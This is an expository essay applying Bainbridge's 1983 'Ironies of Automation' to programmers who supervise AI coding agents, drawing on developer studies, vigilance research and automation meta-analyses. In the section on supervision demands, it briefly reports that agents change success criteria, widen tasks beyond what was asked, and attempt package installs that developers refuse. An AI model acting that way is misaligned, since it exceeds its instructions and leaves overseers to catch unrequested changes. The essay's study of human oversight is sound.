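# Ironies of automation for programmers who supervise coding agents

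## What does a programmer who supervises coding agents do?

The irony of automation, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it in 1983, is that automating a job removes the routine work that keeps a person skilled but leaves that person responsible for the rare failures that need the most skill. Many programmers now have AI systems write most of their code but are still responsible for the result, so their position is somewhat like that of the plant operators Bainbridge wrote about.

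A coding agent is an AI system that plans a software task, edits files, runs commands and tests, and returns finished changes. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two common examples. The programmer who supervises an agent sets its task, checks its work and is responsible for the result.

### One task, from instruction to accepted change

Large language models entered programming in 2021 as autocompletion tools, which suggest the next words or lines as the programmer types. The programmer accepts or ignores each suggestion, and still chooses what to write next, in which file, and when to run it. A coding agent makes these choices instead.

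*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an instruction to a coding agent from a programmer with ten years' experience. The programmer was working on an application in which people mark up passages of text, and wanted users to be able to score each mark from 1 to 4 by pointing at it and pressing a number key. The instruction describes the feature, names a part of the screen to leave alone for now, and lists three steps: extend the stored data, make the application detect the four keys, and draw the score on the screen. The programmer then tells the agent to do only the first step, adding an optional "quality" field to two data types.

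An agent with that instruction would typically search the codebase (all the program's files) for the two definitions and the code that uses them, then draft a short plan. It would edit the definitions and run a command such as the project's tests. If the command reports an error, the error text goes back into the model's input, and the agent edits and runs the command again. When nothing fails, it stops and writes a summary of what it did. It may ask permission for certain steps, such as running a command or installing a software package. Allowing or refusing such a step is called action approval. Two of the programmers in Huang and colleagues' observations refused packages that their agents tried to install.

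The programmer then opens the diff, which shows the lines the change adds to or removes from the existing code. For this first step, it might show two added lines, one in each definition. Reading and testing the change before accepting it is called code review. The programmer who wrote this instruction read the diffs, tried the features in the running application, and asked the agent to make corrections instead of typing them in. By the time the change is accepted and joins the codebase, the programmer has written a lot of English but no code. The second step can then start.

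### Words from the study of automation

Psychologists who study pilots and plant operators have terms for this kind of work. *Monitoring* is watching an automatic system to notice when it goes wrong. *Take-over* is when a person must do the work that the system was doing. Monitoring depends on *vigilance*, the ability to stay attentive when little is happening. *Complacency* is checking an automatic system less closely because it has usually been right. A programmer who skims the fortieth diff because the first thirty-nine were fine is complacent in this sense, even if skimming seems sensible at the time.

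*Situation awareness* is knowing what a system is doing, what that means and what it will do next. Bainbridge's narrower term, *working storage*, means the current mental picture of the system that an operator builds by controlling it. The *out-of-the-loop problem* is that people who have been watching a system instead of controlling it take over more slowly or less well. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) cites an experiment by Endsley and Kiris in which operators were slower to take over after an automated decision aid failed. Endsley and Kiris attributed the delay to the operators' shift from working on the problem to watching it.

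*Skill loss* is the decline of an ability that a person no longer practises. *Failure to build skill* means never acquiring an ability because automation removed the practice needed to learn it.

### From five stages to seven

The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank introduced the term *supervisory control* in their work on undersea teleoperators, which are machines operated from a distance. The term covers any arrangement in which a person directs and monitors a system that acts on its own between interventions. Sheridan later divided the supervisor's job into five stages. The supervisor plans by settling goals, limits and strategy; teaches the machine by turning the plan into commands it can execute; monitors the execution; intervenes by revising the commands or taking more direct control; and learns lessons to use in the next plan.

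Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, asked whether this description fits programmers who supervise agents. They watched 19 developers, each with at least three years' experience, work for about 40 minutes on a task from their own projects with their usual agents. Afterwards each developer drew a diagram of how they had supervised the work. The researchers drafted a scheme of stages from eight sessions and revised it against the other eleven until no new stages appeared, which left them with seven. They then looked for the same stages in Reddit discussions, which gave the counts in the last column.

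| Stage | What the programmer does | Place in Sheridan's scheme | Forum excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | States goal, limits and success criteria in words the agent can act on | Plan, with the first round of Teach | 204 |
| Monitor | Follows the agent's reasoning, commands and edits as they appear | Monitor | 73 |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and attends to something else | None | 74 |
| Review | Checks the finished work against what was wanted | Part of Monitor | 366 |
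| Teach | Prompts again to correct the result | Teach, after an intervention | 127 |
| Manual fix | Edits the code directly | The direct-control side of Intervene | 40 |
| Update assets | Writes lessons into files that guide later tasks | Learn | 230 |

The first round of teaching became part of planning because an agent acts on ordinary language. Sheridan's supervisor had to translate a plan into the machine's commands, whereas a developer who has written the plan in enough detail has already instructed the agent. "The planning itself was the teaching," one participant said. Developers repeated the planning stage several times, often with the agent criticising the draft, before they let the agent start work.

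The new Wait stage exists because agents can work for long stretches without human input. Participants insisted that watching an agent is different from leaving it alone. One used the time to plan and start another task. A second did other work or "just watch[ed] YouTube". A third read the agent's output for a while, went away, came back, and stopped the run if something looked badly off. The sessions probably understate how much programmers leave agents alone, because someone sharing a screen and thinking aloud for a researcher is not free to walk away.

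Waiting also affects when supervisors find errors. Supervisors can catch a mistake as it happens if they are watching, but otherwise they find it in the finished diff, after the agent has built on it. That is why Park and colleagues had to make Review its own stage. Sheridan counted assessing results as part of monitoring, but Park's participants treated it as a separate activity. They ran the tests, read the diff, tried the feature by hand, and repeated the process until they were satisfied. One said that a plan never captures everything intended, that the agent fills the gaps by guessing, and that the guesses become visible only during review.

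The learning stage changed most. In Sheridan's scheme, the supervisor's own understanding improves with experience. Park and colleagues found developers writing what they had learned into files that the agent reads at the start of later tasks, such as project documentation or standing instructions. One forum contributor requires the agent to record every mistake it makes in a file. Another holds a retrospective at each milestone, which produces new instruction files. The practice is sensible because an agent does not otherwise carry lessons over to its next task. But a recorded lesson improves the agent's next run whether or not the supervisor remembers it, so a person can go through this stage without learning much.

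Some developers resist that. They wrote on forums that they keep short documents for their own use, to remember what they were doing after a break, or that they follow the agent's work to keep a mental model of the code. One occasionally rewrites a risky function without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head".

### What programmers talk about when they talk about supervision

The forum counts need careful interpretation. Park and colleagues began with 41,757 posts from three programming communities between May and August 2026. They used a language model to find passages about supervision, kept the 102 threads richest in such passages, and randomly selected 30 of those for close reading. Three of the researchers corrected the model's tags, which resulted in 1,114 excerpts. A third of these concern review, about 7% concern monitoring, roughly the same share concern waiting, and fewer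 than 4% concern a manual fix.

These numbers measure how often developers discuss each activity, so they cannot show that monitoring takes up 7% of a supervisor's day. People post about practices they are proud of or stuck on, and they have little to write about half-watching a scrolling terminal and even less about making a two-line edit by hand. The selection also favoured threads full of workflow advice. The numbers are better evidence that developers think the difficulty lies in judging finished work.

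Three demands on developers recurred in the discussions. Developers had to keep agents to what they had been asked to do, because agents changed criteria, widened the task or built on assumptions they had made earlier. Developers also had to enforce standards that working code can fail to meet, such as being brief and free of duplication. Finally, they had to maintain some understanding of code they had not written.

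They put much of their ingenuity into avoiding having to meet these demands themselves. They worked on the plan so that less would go wrong later; one recommended writing a single line that states what counts as done, so that anything else the agent starts on is a detour. They also automated the supervision itself. Some had one company's model review the work of another's, on the theory that the two miss different mistakes. Others wrote hooks, small programs that run automatically at a fixed point, for instance to launch the relevant test after every edit. One built a relay that passes messages between two agents and, whenever something odd happens, stops and alerts the developer. In arrangements like these, the person monitors by exception, seeing only what the automatic checks flag.

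InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a proposed change to Claude Code that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. It also reports the claim by Anthropic's Claude Code team that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase.

### How the job changed in two years

The shift towards checking began before agents were common. Vella and Blincoe surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, with the same questions each time. All the engineers already used AI coding tools, mostly GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT. The first round had 158 respondents and the second had 101, with 95 people answering both. In the second round, 82% said they spent less time writing code than they would without AI, and 2% said they spent more.

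Reviewing barely grew, though one would expect it to have grown to match. On a five-point scale where 3 means "about the same", it averaged 3.15 in the second round and was the only one of six tasks above the midpoint. Among the 88 people in the matched comparison, the balance between verification (reviewing, testing, debugging) and creation (designing, writing, refactoring) shifted significantly towards verification, from 0.26 to 0.53 points, though neither group of tasks changed significantly by itself. Vella and Blincoe suspect that engineers do not think of judging an AI's output as "testing" or "code review", and so do not report it under those headings. They propose a separate category, *supervisory engineering work*, which consists of directing the tool, evaluating what it returns, and correcting it.

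In both rounds, 84% of the same people said the tools had made them more productive. But the share who reported that AI had worsened their concentration, their mental effort or the speed of feedback on their work rose from 14% to 27%. All of this is self-reported, and people who had stopped using the tools were not eligible.

Vella and Blincoe argue that this work differs from the passive monitoring in the older research because the engineer stays active and decides prompt by prompt who does what. That description fit tools that stopped after every answer, but it fits less well when a developer starts an agent and goes off to plan something else.

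Between August and October 2025, Huang and colleagues observed 13 experienced developers working with agents and surveyed 99 more, whom they found through AI-related projects on GitHub. The developers controlled the agents closely. They gave the agent a median of 1.8 steps per prompt, and two who had plans of more than 70 steps never let it execute more than six at once. Nine of the 13, all working in areas they knew, carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three who were working outside their field did not necessarily read the code, and instead watched the agent's decisions and the program's behaviour. No survey respondent thought agents were fit to work with complete autonomy.

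Less than a year later, one contributor to the forums that Park and colleagues studied described agents that run "for days without interruption". One enthusiast's post doesn't show what the average programmer does, but the 2025 observations include nothing close to this.

### How much of the code agents write

The highest figures come from Anthropic, which both makes an agent and uses it. On October 26, the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an application to sell shares to the public. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reports from the prospectus that the company's model, Claude, wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times the daily volume of 2024. Montoro adds that the company does not specify what counts as a contribution. The second figure is therefore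 especially hard to interpret, since the amount of software produced may not have grown as much as the amount of code.

*Anthropic 平台工程团队全面采用 Claude 编码* (杨, 2026) cites an earlier Anthropic report that, as of May, Claude wrote over 80% of the lines that entered the company's production codebase. The article also quotes Katelyn Lesse, who leads Anthropic's platform engineering team, as saying in October that Claude writes all of that team's code. Her engineers design the systems and decide how to verify them. When they moved a large codebase from one programming language to another, they designed the checks on the result, and agents wrote the code and did much of the checking. Agents there may already repair tests with no human involved.

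*Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic in August. With that many agents, nobody is reading along with each one.

Anthropic is an extreme case. Huang and colleagues cite survey figures from 2025 showing that about half of professional developers used AI tools daily and a quarter used agents at least weekly. Agents have improved quickly since then, so both figures are probably too low for late 2026.

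### What goes and what stays

Most of the work that agents take over used to fill the programmer's day. Engineers told Vella and Blincoe that they no longer write much boilerplate (standard code that varies little from program to program), small functions or repetitive structures, and that they ask an AI about syntax and error messages before they search for themselves. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 26 respondents called agents suitable for tedious or repetitive tasks, 25 for boilerplate and 20 for documentation, and none called them unsuitable for any of these. The answers were similar for writing tests and for simple restructuring of existing code. Agents now also run the tests after each edit and track down the causes of failures, and where a second agent reviews the first one's work, it looks for obvious mistakes.

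The programmer still decides what the software should do and what the agent must not touch, settles the architecture, supplies knowledge of the business that nobody has written down, compares the result with what was intended, and takes responsibility for it. In the 2025 study, fifteen respondents thought agents were unsuitable for work that depends on such knowledge, while two thought they were suitable.

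Programmers also still write some code by hand, though less than the name of the "Manual fix" stage might suggest. Park and colleagues found that developers took over when the change was simple, when doing it themselves was quicker, or when they expected further prompting not to help. Only the last case resembles the takeover that worried Bainbridge.

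## What are the ironies of automation?

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is a five-page paper about process industries, where operators keep a plant's output close to a target, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge worried about operators taking over from automation in the control room of an industrial plant. She used "irony" to mean a set of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what one would expect.

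The argument breaks down into eight premises and a conclusion, although Bainbridge did not number them:

1. Practice keeps manual and cognitive skills sharp, and knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback.
2. Automation removes that practice.
3. The operator keeps whatever tasks the designer could not automate.
4. Abnormal conditions demand more skill than average, and a lighter workload.
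5. Nobody can watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour.
6. Take-over needs working storage, which takes time to build.
7. A person cannot check, in real time, a computer that has the job because it decides better than people do.
8. The first supervisors live on skills from their years of manual work, which their successors will not have.

The conclusion is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

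In this argument, an operator can lack attention, current knowledge of the process, or long-term skill while having the other two. A veteran who ran the plant by hand until last week is skilled but may still miss a rare fault in the second hour of a quiet shift. The same veteran, called in from home for an emergency, is alert and skilled but doesn't know what the process has been doing. A trainee who has watched closely all morning may know the plant's state but not how to bring it back under control. Evidence that people miss rare faults therefore doesn't show that they lose skill, and an alarm that makes up for inattention doesn't restore lost skill.

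### Long-term skill

Operators often have to make a step change, moving a process from one steady level to another. Bainbridge cites several studies, from a 1974 collection by Edwards and Lees, that compared how experienced and inexperienced operators did this. The experienced operators made as few adjustments as possible, and the output moved quickly and smoothly to its new level. With the inexperienced operators, it swung above and below the target. An experienced operator knows beforehand how large an adjustment to make and when, while a beginner has to try one, wait for the effect and correct it.

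When operators stop practising, the size and timing of their adjustments suffer most, so a once-experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like a beginner. If the output starts to swing after the operator takes over, it is hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was too big. Correcting for clumsy adjustments then adds work at a bad moment.

Operators need cognitive skill because they have no ready-made response to an unfamiliar fault. They have to invent one, which requires knowing how the process behaves. Bainbridge gives two reasons why this knowledge depends on practice. First, people retrieve knowledge more efficiently if they use it often. She asks readers to think of a school subject they once passed an exam in and have ignored since. Second, people acquire this kind of knowledge only by acting on it and finding out whether it worked.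 Operators taught it in a classroom, without practical exercises, probably won't understand much of it, because they have no framework to fit it into, and won't remember much either.

The step-change studies show that beginners control a process less well than experts, but they do not show that experts turn back into beginners. Bainbridge cites no study that followed operators after automation took over their work. She also gives no rate of decline, so her argument is compatible with operators getting rusty in a month or in ten years. The second premise hardly needs a study, since an operator does not practise adjustments that a machine is making. How much practice disappears depends on how often the operator has to step in.

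### The tasks that remain

Designers who consider the operator unreliable and inefficient, and so try to eliminate the operator, still leave that person the tasks the designers cannot think how to automate. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and the designers may have given little thought to supporting the person who does them. Bainbridge is describing how engineers worked, but she cites no survey of designers. She adds that designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems, but the people who had collected figures on this were reluctant to publish them because the figures were hard to interpret.

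The operator is left mostly with monitoring and taking over from the automation. Taking over is demanding because, by the time a person has to step in, something has probably gone wrong with the process, and controlling it will need unusual actions. Bainbridge concludes that the operator should be more skilled and less busy than average, but an out-of-practice operator whose output keeps swinging is neither. Calling a more experienced colleague doesn't help if that colleague hasn't been practising either.

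This premise rests on reasoning alone, and Bainbridge acknowledges an exception. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the automatic system can do it without a person stepping in. The premise is strongest when stopping is costly or impossible, as with an aircraft in flight.

### Attention

The limit on attention has the clearest experimental support of the eight premises. Bainbridge cites many vigilance studies, particularly Mackworth's 1950 research, showing that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little is happening. She concludes that watching for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" and that an automatic alarm has to do it.

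Even with an alarm, somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working, and operators do not watch equipment closely after it has worked acceptably for a long time. The classic way to make them pay attention was to have them log the readings, but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

"Impossible" may be too strong. In a 2017 retrospective also titled *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch restates the finding more mildly, saying that the quality of visual monitoring deteriorates after about half an hour. An operator whose attention has declined will miss more faults but may still catch some, and whether that is good enough depends on the consequences of a missed fault.

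Operators who control a plant by hand notice odd behaviour in the variables they use to control it, but Bainbridge thought they might be just as poor as people who supervise automated plants at noticing changes in the other variables. On this view, manual control helps because it gives a person a reason to look. Strauch cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel that is consistent with this, in which people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people monitoring an automated one.

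### Current knowledge

Working storage holds instrument readings and the results of predictions and decisions the operator has already made, including what the process will probably do next and what to do about it. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been monitoring and must act at once has minimal information to act on.

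The idea goes back to *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task* (Bainbridge, 1974), a study of how people share out electricity among five steel-making furnaces. The steelworks could use only a fixed amount of electricity in each half-hour and paid severe penalties for exceeding it. Each furnace had a cycle of about five hours, in which some stages took a great deal of power and others took little or none. Experienced operators and university students did the job on a computer simulation and thought aloud as they worked.

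When power consumption is too high, an operator can cut the supply to one of the furnaces. This disturbs the steel-making unnecessarily if another furnace is about to finish a stage that uses a lot of power, because total consumption will fall anyway. Experienced operators could anticipate this because they kept reviewing the furnaces whenever consumption was within limits. They noted each furnace's current and next stage, and if the next change would cause trouble, they chose a response in advance. They often relied on their memory of these reviews instead of reading the display again. Beginners reacted to errors after they appeared and only slowly learned to allow for future events. They also went through the furnaces in alphabetical order, whereas experienced operators grouped those at the same stage.

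The picture could also mislead. An operator might plan an adjustment, fail to revise the plan when another furnace changed stage, and then make the adjustment though it was no longer needed.

The study is good evidence that skilled operators have a mental picture of the process, and weaker evidence about people who lack one. Everyone in it was controlling by hand, so it did not test taking over from an automatic system. Measures of how people controlled the power showed little difference between the operators and the students. The contrast between experience and inexperience comes from what they said aloud. The figure of 15 to 30 minutes is an observation about working habits in control rooms, and the 1983 paper cites no measurement for it.

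Bainbridge also excluded the fastest failures from this premise. When a process fails within seconds and without warning, an up-to-date picture of it would not help even an operator in full control, so the response must be automatic.

### Checking a machine that decides better

A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. If engineers can specify the decisions completely, a computer makes them faster than a person, takes more factors into account and applies the criteria more accurately. Even an operator who is alert, well informed and in practice therefore cannot check each decision as it happens.

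The operator can still judge whether the computer's decisions look acceptable overall. But if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". In complex operations, such as a batch process whose variables must follow a set course over time, the operator also needs special training or displays to know what correct behaviour looks like.

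Bainbridge reached this premise by argument. The closest her paper comes to evidence is a study Ephrath reported in a 1980 talk, in which a computer aid made the whole system perform worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer's. The premise also depends on the assumption that checking a decision takes about as much speed and ability as making it. That is often true of continuous control, but a slower, less accurate person can still catch a bad decision if anyone could recognise its results.

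### The next generation, and the conclusion

In 1983, former manual operators were monitoring the new automated plants. Bainbridge reported "some concern" that the plants depended on these operators' skills, which later operators could not be expected to have. The concern follows from the claim that knowledge develops only through use. It is about later operators never building the skills, rather than experienced operators losing them. Bainbridge presented this as a worry about the future and offered no data on later operators.

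Operators of a plant that sounds alarms throughout the day get a lot of experience of controlling it and thinking about it as part of their normal work. If a plant runs for months without needing anyone, its operators get almost none, so training has to provide the practice instead. Bainbridge called this "perhaps the final irony". A more reliable system needs a person less often, but keeping that person competent takes more training per intervention. Bainbridge suggested regular periods of hands-on control or practice on a simulator.

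She worded the conclusion cautiously, and it doesn't need all eight premises. Even if monitoring were easy, or operators could pick up the state of a process in a minute, a system that rarely failed would still deprive them of practice. The conclusion does need the long-term skill claim and the assumption that a person will still have to step in when something unusual happens. The 1983 paper has the least direct evidence for the long-term skill claim, so later studies of pilots, operators and doctors matter a good deal to it.

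### What the argument leaves open

Bainbridge also reviewed studies in which automation helped, and did not claim that it makes performance worse overall. Ephrath and Young found in 1981 that people controlled a single variable better by hand, but that an autopilot improved performance in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator. In another 1981 experiment, by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots using an autopilot reported planning in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but planning more when the emergency was in the aircraft itself. Johannsen and Rouse suggested that the autopilot freed the pilots to think about other things in an emergency.

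Operators have to check a computer that is assumed to be better at the job than they are. A plant could therefore run better under automatic control on nearly every day of the year and still be in trouble when its operators had to take over. Bainbridge claimed only that automating a process does not necessarily remove the difficulties, and that resolving them might take more technical ingenuity than the automation itself.

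She also thought automation could make the job worse. At one automated plant, managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Monitoring is boring but carries heavy responsibility, and it gives people no chance to acquire or maintain the skills they need to handle that responsibility. Workers also get much of their status from skill, and those who have lost it may insist on high pay as the last sign of a status the job no longer justifies. Her evidence on satisfaction was a preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues, which found that operators felt a greater sense of achievement where the process was easy to control, the interface was good and the work was varied. Those are correlations, and the plants may have differed in other ways.

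### From control rooms to coding agents

Strauch reports that Google Scholar listed 1,800 works citing Bainbridge's paper by November 2016. Most of the discussion concerned aircraft, industrial plants and, later, self-driving cars. Writers gradually applied the paper's argument to software, each taking up a different part of it.

Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation ... still going strong at 30?*, reviewed cases from aviation, financial trading and cloud computing (renting computing power over the internet). They found that the ironies persisted even though technology had become faster and more reliable. They also described a new irony, in which cheap cloud resources can lead to less dependable systems when developers bypass their company's procedures. This is related to the 1983 argument rather than a clear instance of it, because it concerns developers who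 build systems and arises from low cost instead of lost practice. They drew on published and reported cases, which they acknowledged could not establish how common the problems were.

Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues shifted the focus to programming in *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024). They reviewed studies of people using generative AI, mostly programmers with autocompletion tools such as GitHub Copilot, and identified four reasons why some of them worked less productively with it. People spend their time evaluating output instead of producing it. New chores, such as wording prompts and adapting the answers, disrupt their usual workflow. Suggestions interrupt their thinking. The tools also tend to make easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder.

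The last of these closely follows Bainbridge's warning that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. In one of the studies that Simkute and colleagues reviewed, the most successful Copilot users divided a problem into very small tasks that the tool could complete. Dividing the problem was the demanding part, and the tool didn't help with it. Programmers in another study seemed to lack something like working storage. They said they had trouble debugging generated code because they had no intuition about where the bug might be.

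All four causes operate while a person is working, and none involves an ability declining over the years. Simkute and colleagues therefore applied the claims about attention and current knowledge to programming, but did not test the claim about long-term skill. The interruptions they describe come mainly from autocompletion. A coding agent that works alone for an hour interrupts its supervisor less, but leaves more to evaluate at the end.

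Writers in the software industry then applied the argument to agents. Reinbold (2025), in *Ironies of Agentic AI*, warned that developers could become "automation babysitters" whose expertise fades while their employers depend on it more. The essay supports this by analogy with pilots and plant operators and gives no data on developers. Reinbold also quotes a later comment by Bainbridge that she had written her paper before she owned a personal computer, but that the questions evidently remained.

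The fullest application is a pair of essays by Friedrichsen. *AI and the ironies of automation* goes through the 1983 paper almost line by line and applies its claims about fading skill, slow recall, the next generation, monitoring and status to people who supervise AI agents. The second essay addresses the objection that a plant operator may have only seconds to act, while an office worker usually has longer. Friedrichsen accepts the difference but thinks employers partly cancel it out. If a company expects agents to produce work far faster than people can, the person who checks that work has to understand it at that speed too, often under stress.

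Friedrichsen's most concrete example is the plan that an agent writes for approval before it starts work. These plans often run to more than 50 or 100 lines, sometimes several hundred, all in the same confident tone. Most are fine, so a reader who has approved many of them is likely to miss a serious mistake, which may be a single wrong inference more than a hundred lines down. Control-room designers work hard to make rare faults easy to see, and Friedrichsen calls the long plan probably the worst possible interface for spotting them.

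Friedrichsen adds a difficulty that Bainbridge did not discuss. Supervisors have to direct agents as well as watch them, which is much like managing people. New managers usually get training for this, but Friedrichsen had not seen anyone get any before taking charge of agents.

The essays' evidence on long-term skill consists of a prediction and one personal experience. Friedrichsen, who now codes only occasionally, has to look up things that used to come from memory and takes much longer to finish a task than when coding daily, though general experience still helps a great deal. Friedrichsen thought the decline was not yet visible among people who supervised agents, because they had started only a few months earlier and still did much of the work themselves.

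## What happened to operators' skills after earlier automation?

Friedrichsen expected skills to fade among programmers who supervise agents, but thought it was too early to see this. Other occupations have used automation for longer. Airline pilots have flown with autopilots and flight computers for decades, and psychologists have tested how well people watch instruments since the Second World War.

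However, most of the experiments lasted only minutes or hours, which is too short for a skill to fade. Far fewer studies tested people who had worked with automation for years.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

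Mackworth built a clock face with a single pointer that moved in small jumps, about one a second. Twelve times in half an hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer made a double jump, and the volunteer had to press a key. A typical session lasted two hours. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of the book *Workload Transition*, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour and more slowly after that. Later experimenters confirmed the decline many times and found that at least half of the eventual loss comes in the first 15 minutes and that the decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes.

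People keeping watch get worse at detecting signals from the start and then level off, often at a rate that is mediocre but far from zero. Bainbridge's limit of half an hour is therefore slightly misleading, because it suggests that people watch well for thirty minutes and then fail. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces results from three laboratories in which volunteers detected between two-thirds and 85% of the signals at the start of the watch and between half and three-quarters by the end.

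Mackworth also found that the decline shrank or disappeared when people got a telephone call in the middle of the watch, a half-hour break, or feedback on their performance. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Since the 1960s they have mostly used signal detection theory, which treats the observer as someone weighing uncertain evidence. Each event, whether a real signal or just noise, gives the observer an impression of some strength, and the observer reports a signal if the impression is stronger than a chosen threshold, called the criterion. How well the observer can tell signals from noise is called sensitivity, written d′:

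d′ = (average impression from signals − average impression from noise) ÷ standard deviation of the impressions

An observer may detect fewer signals because sensitivity (d′) has fallen, making signals harder to distinguish from noise, or because the criterion has risen, so the observer requires stronger evidence before pressing the key. False alarms help to tell these apart, because a stricter criterion reduces both false alarms and correct detections, while a loss of sensitivity alone need not reduce false alarms.

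In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory found that only the criterion for reporting a signal changed during a watch, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of real signals from 2% to 36%. They found that sensitivity did not change but the criterion became stricter over time, especially when signals were rare. Observers may also look away or daydream for part of the watch, which produces data that resemble a mixture of both changes. The disagreement matters in practice because an observer who is daydreaming needs an alarm, whereas one who has become reluctant to report doubtful signals is still looking at the display.

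It is also unclear how far results from watching a simple clock apply to a control room. Adams and colleagues gave people between 6 and 36 sources to watch and found little or no decline over several hours, although the observers missed many signals throughout. Jerison gave people three displays and found that they got worse from the first signal onwards. More complicated monitoring may hold attention better or overload it, and nobody has worked out exactly when each happens.

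### Checking less when the machine is usually right

Mackworth's volunteers had no automatic system to rely on, but the 40 participants in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) did. They used a simple flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered a target with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks while the computer monitored a set of gauges. The computer sometimes missed a fault, and the participant was supposed to catch it.

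*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the method in detail for 24 adults. In every ten-minute period, one of four gauges drifted out of position 16 times, and anyone who noticed a drift that the computer had missed had ten seconds to press a key. For half the participants, the computer caught the same number of drifts in every period, 14 for some and 9 for the others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one period to the next. All 24 knew that the computer was unreliable and that they had to supervise it.

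The people with the inconsistent computer did much better. After four periods they were catching over 80% of the drifts that it missed, while detection stayed low among those whose computer performed the same way all the time. Surprisingly, it made no significant difference whether the consistent computer caught 14 drifts and missed an eighth of them, or caught 9 and missed nearly half. Parasuraman and colleagues had expected consistency to matter because they thought people form an opinion of a machine early and stop revising it if its behaviour never changes.

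In the last 20 minutes, the computer stopped detecting any drifts. The people used to a consistent computer then began to notice more of them, but still noticed fewer than the others did.

In the 1993 paper, people whose only task was watching the gauges noticed the computer's failures very efficiently, however reliable the computer was. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) also concluded in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. On this evidence, complacency has more to do with how busy people divide their time than with laziness. Someone who also has to steer by hand has some reason to neglect gauges that a computer is already watching.

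This seems to contradict Mackworth, whose volunteers had only one thing to do and still got worse. The signals may explain the difference, since people miss brief signals more often. A drifting gauge stayed wrong for up to ten seconds, while a double jump was over at once. The simulator's computer was also much less reliable than any real autopilot. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would also be a problem with automation that was right at least 99% of the time, but they did not test this.

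### Taking over, and levels of automation

Studies of take-over usually compare *levels of automation*, which describe how a task is divided between person and machine. Sheridan and Verplank proposed a scale of these levels in 1978. Near the bottom, the computer offers a set of options and the person chooses. Higher up, the computer chooses an option and carries it out unless the person vetoes it. At the top, the computer decides and acts alone.

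Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens later added that a machine can take over different stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action or carrying the action out. In a hospital, for example, one system might flag an abnormal symptom, another might suggest a diagnosis, a third might recommend a treatment, and an automatic pump might deliver it. A coding agent working on its own performs all four stages.

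*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) describes the experiment mentioned earlier, in which an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists, automated a navigation task. People's slow decisions after the system failed were associated with poor situation awareness, and how much awareness they lost depended largely on how much control they had kept. The results favoured intermediate levels of automation.

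Single experiments like this one have produced mixed results, so in 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 of them. Each compared at least two degrees of automation, where "more" meant a higher level, a later stage or both. Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects in a usable form, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment, by degree of automation and by performance, and compared the two rankings with a statistic called Kendall's tau. Without ties, it is

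τ = (C − D) ÷ (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs of conditions that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. A tau of +1 means that performance always improved with more automation, and −1 that it always got worse.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
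| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally helped operators while it worked but left them worse off when it failed. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall. They found no intermediate level of automation that gave the benefits without the risk, and each increase seemed to add some risk.

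Manual performance after a breakdown seemed to suffer much more when the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. Among six experiments that crossed this boundary, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people stay more aware of the situation when they choose actions than when they only read analyses. But only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same group of researchers, two of whom also worked on the meta-analysis. It is plausible that crossing this boundary matters, but there is little evidence for it so far.

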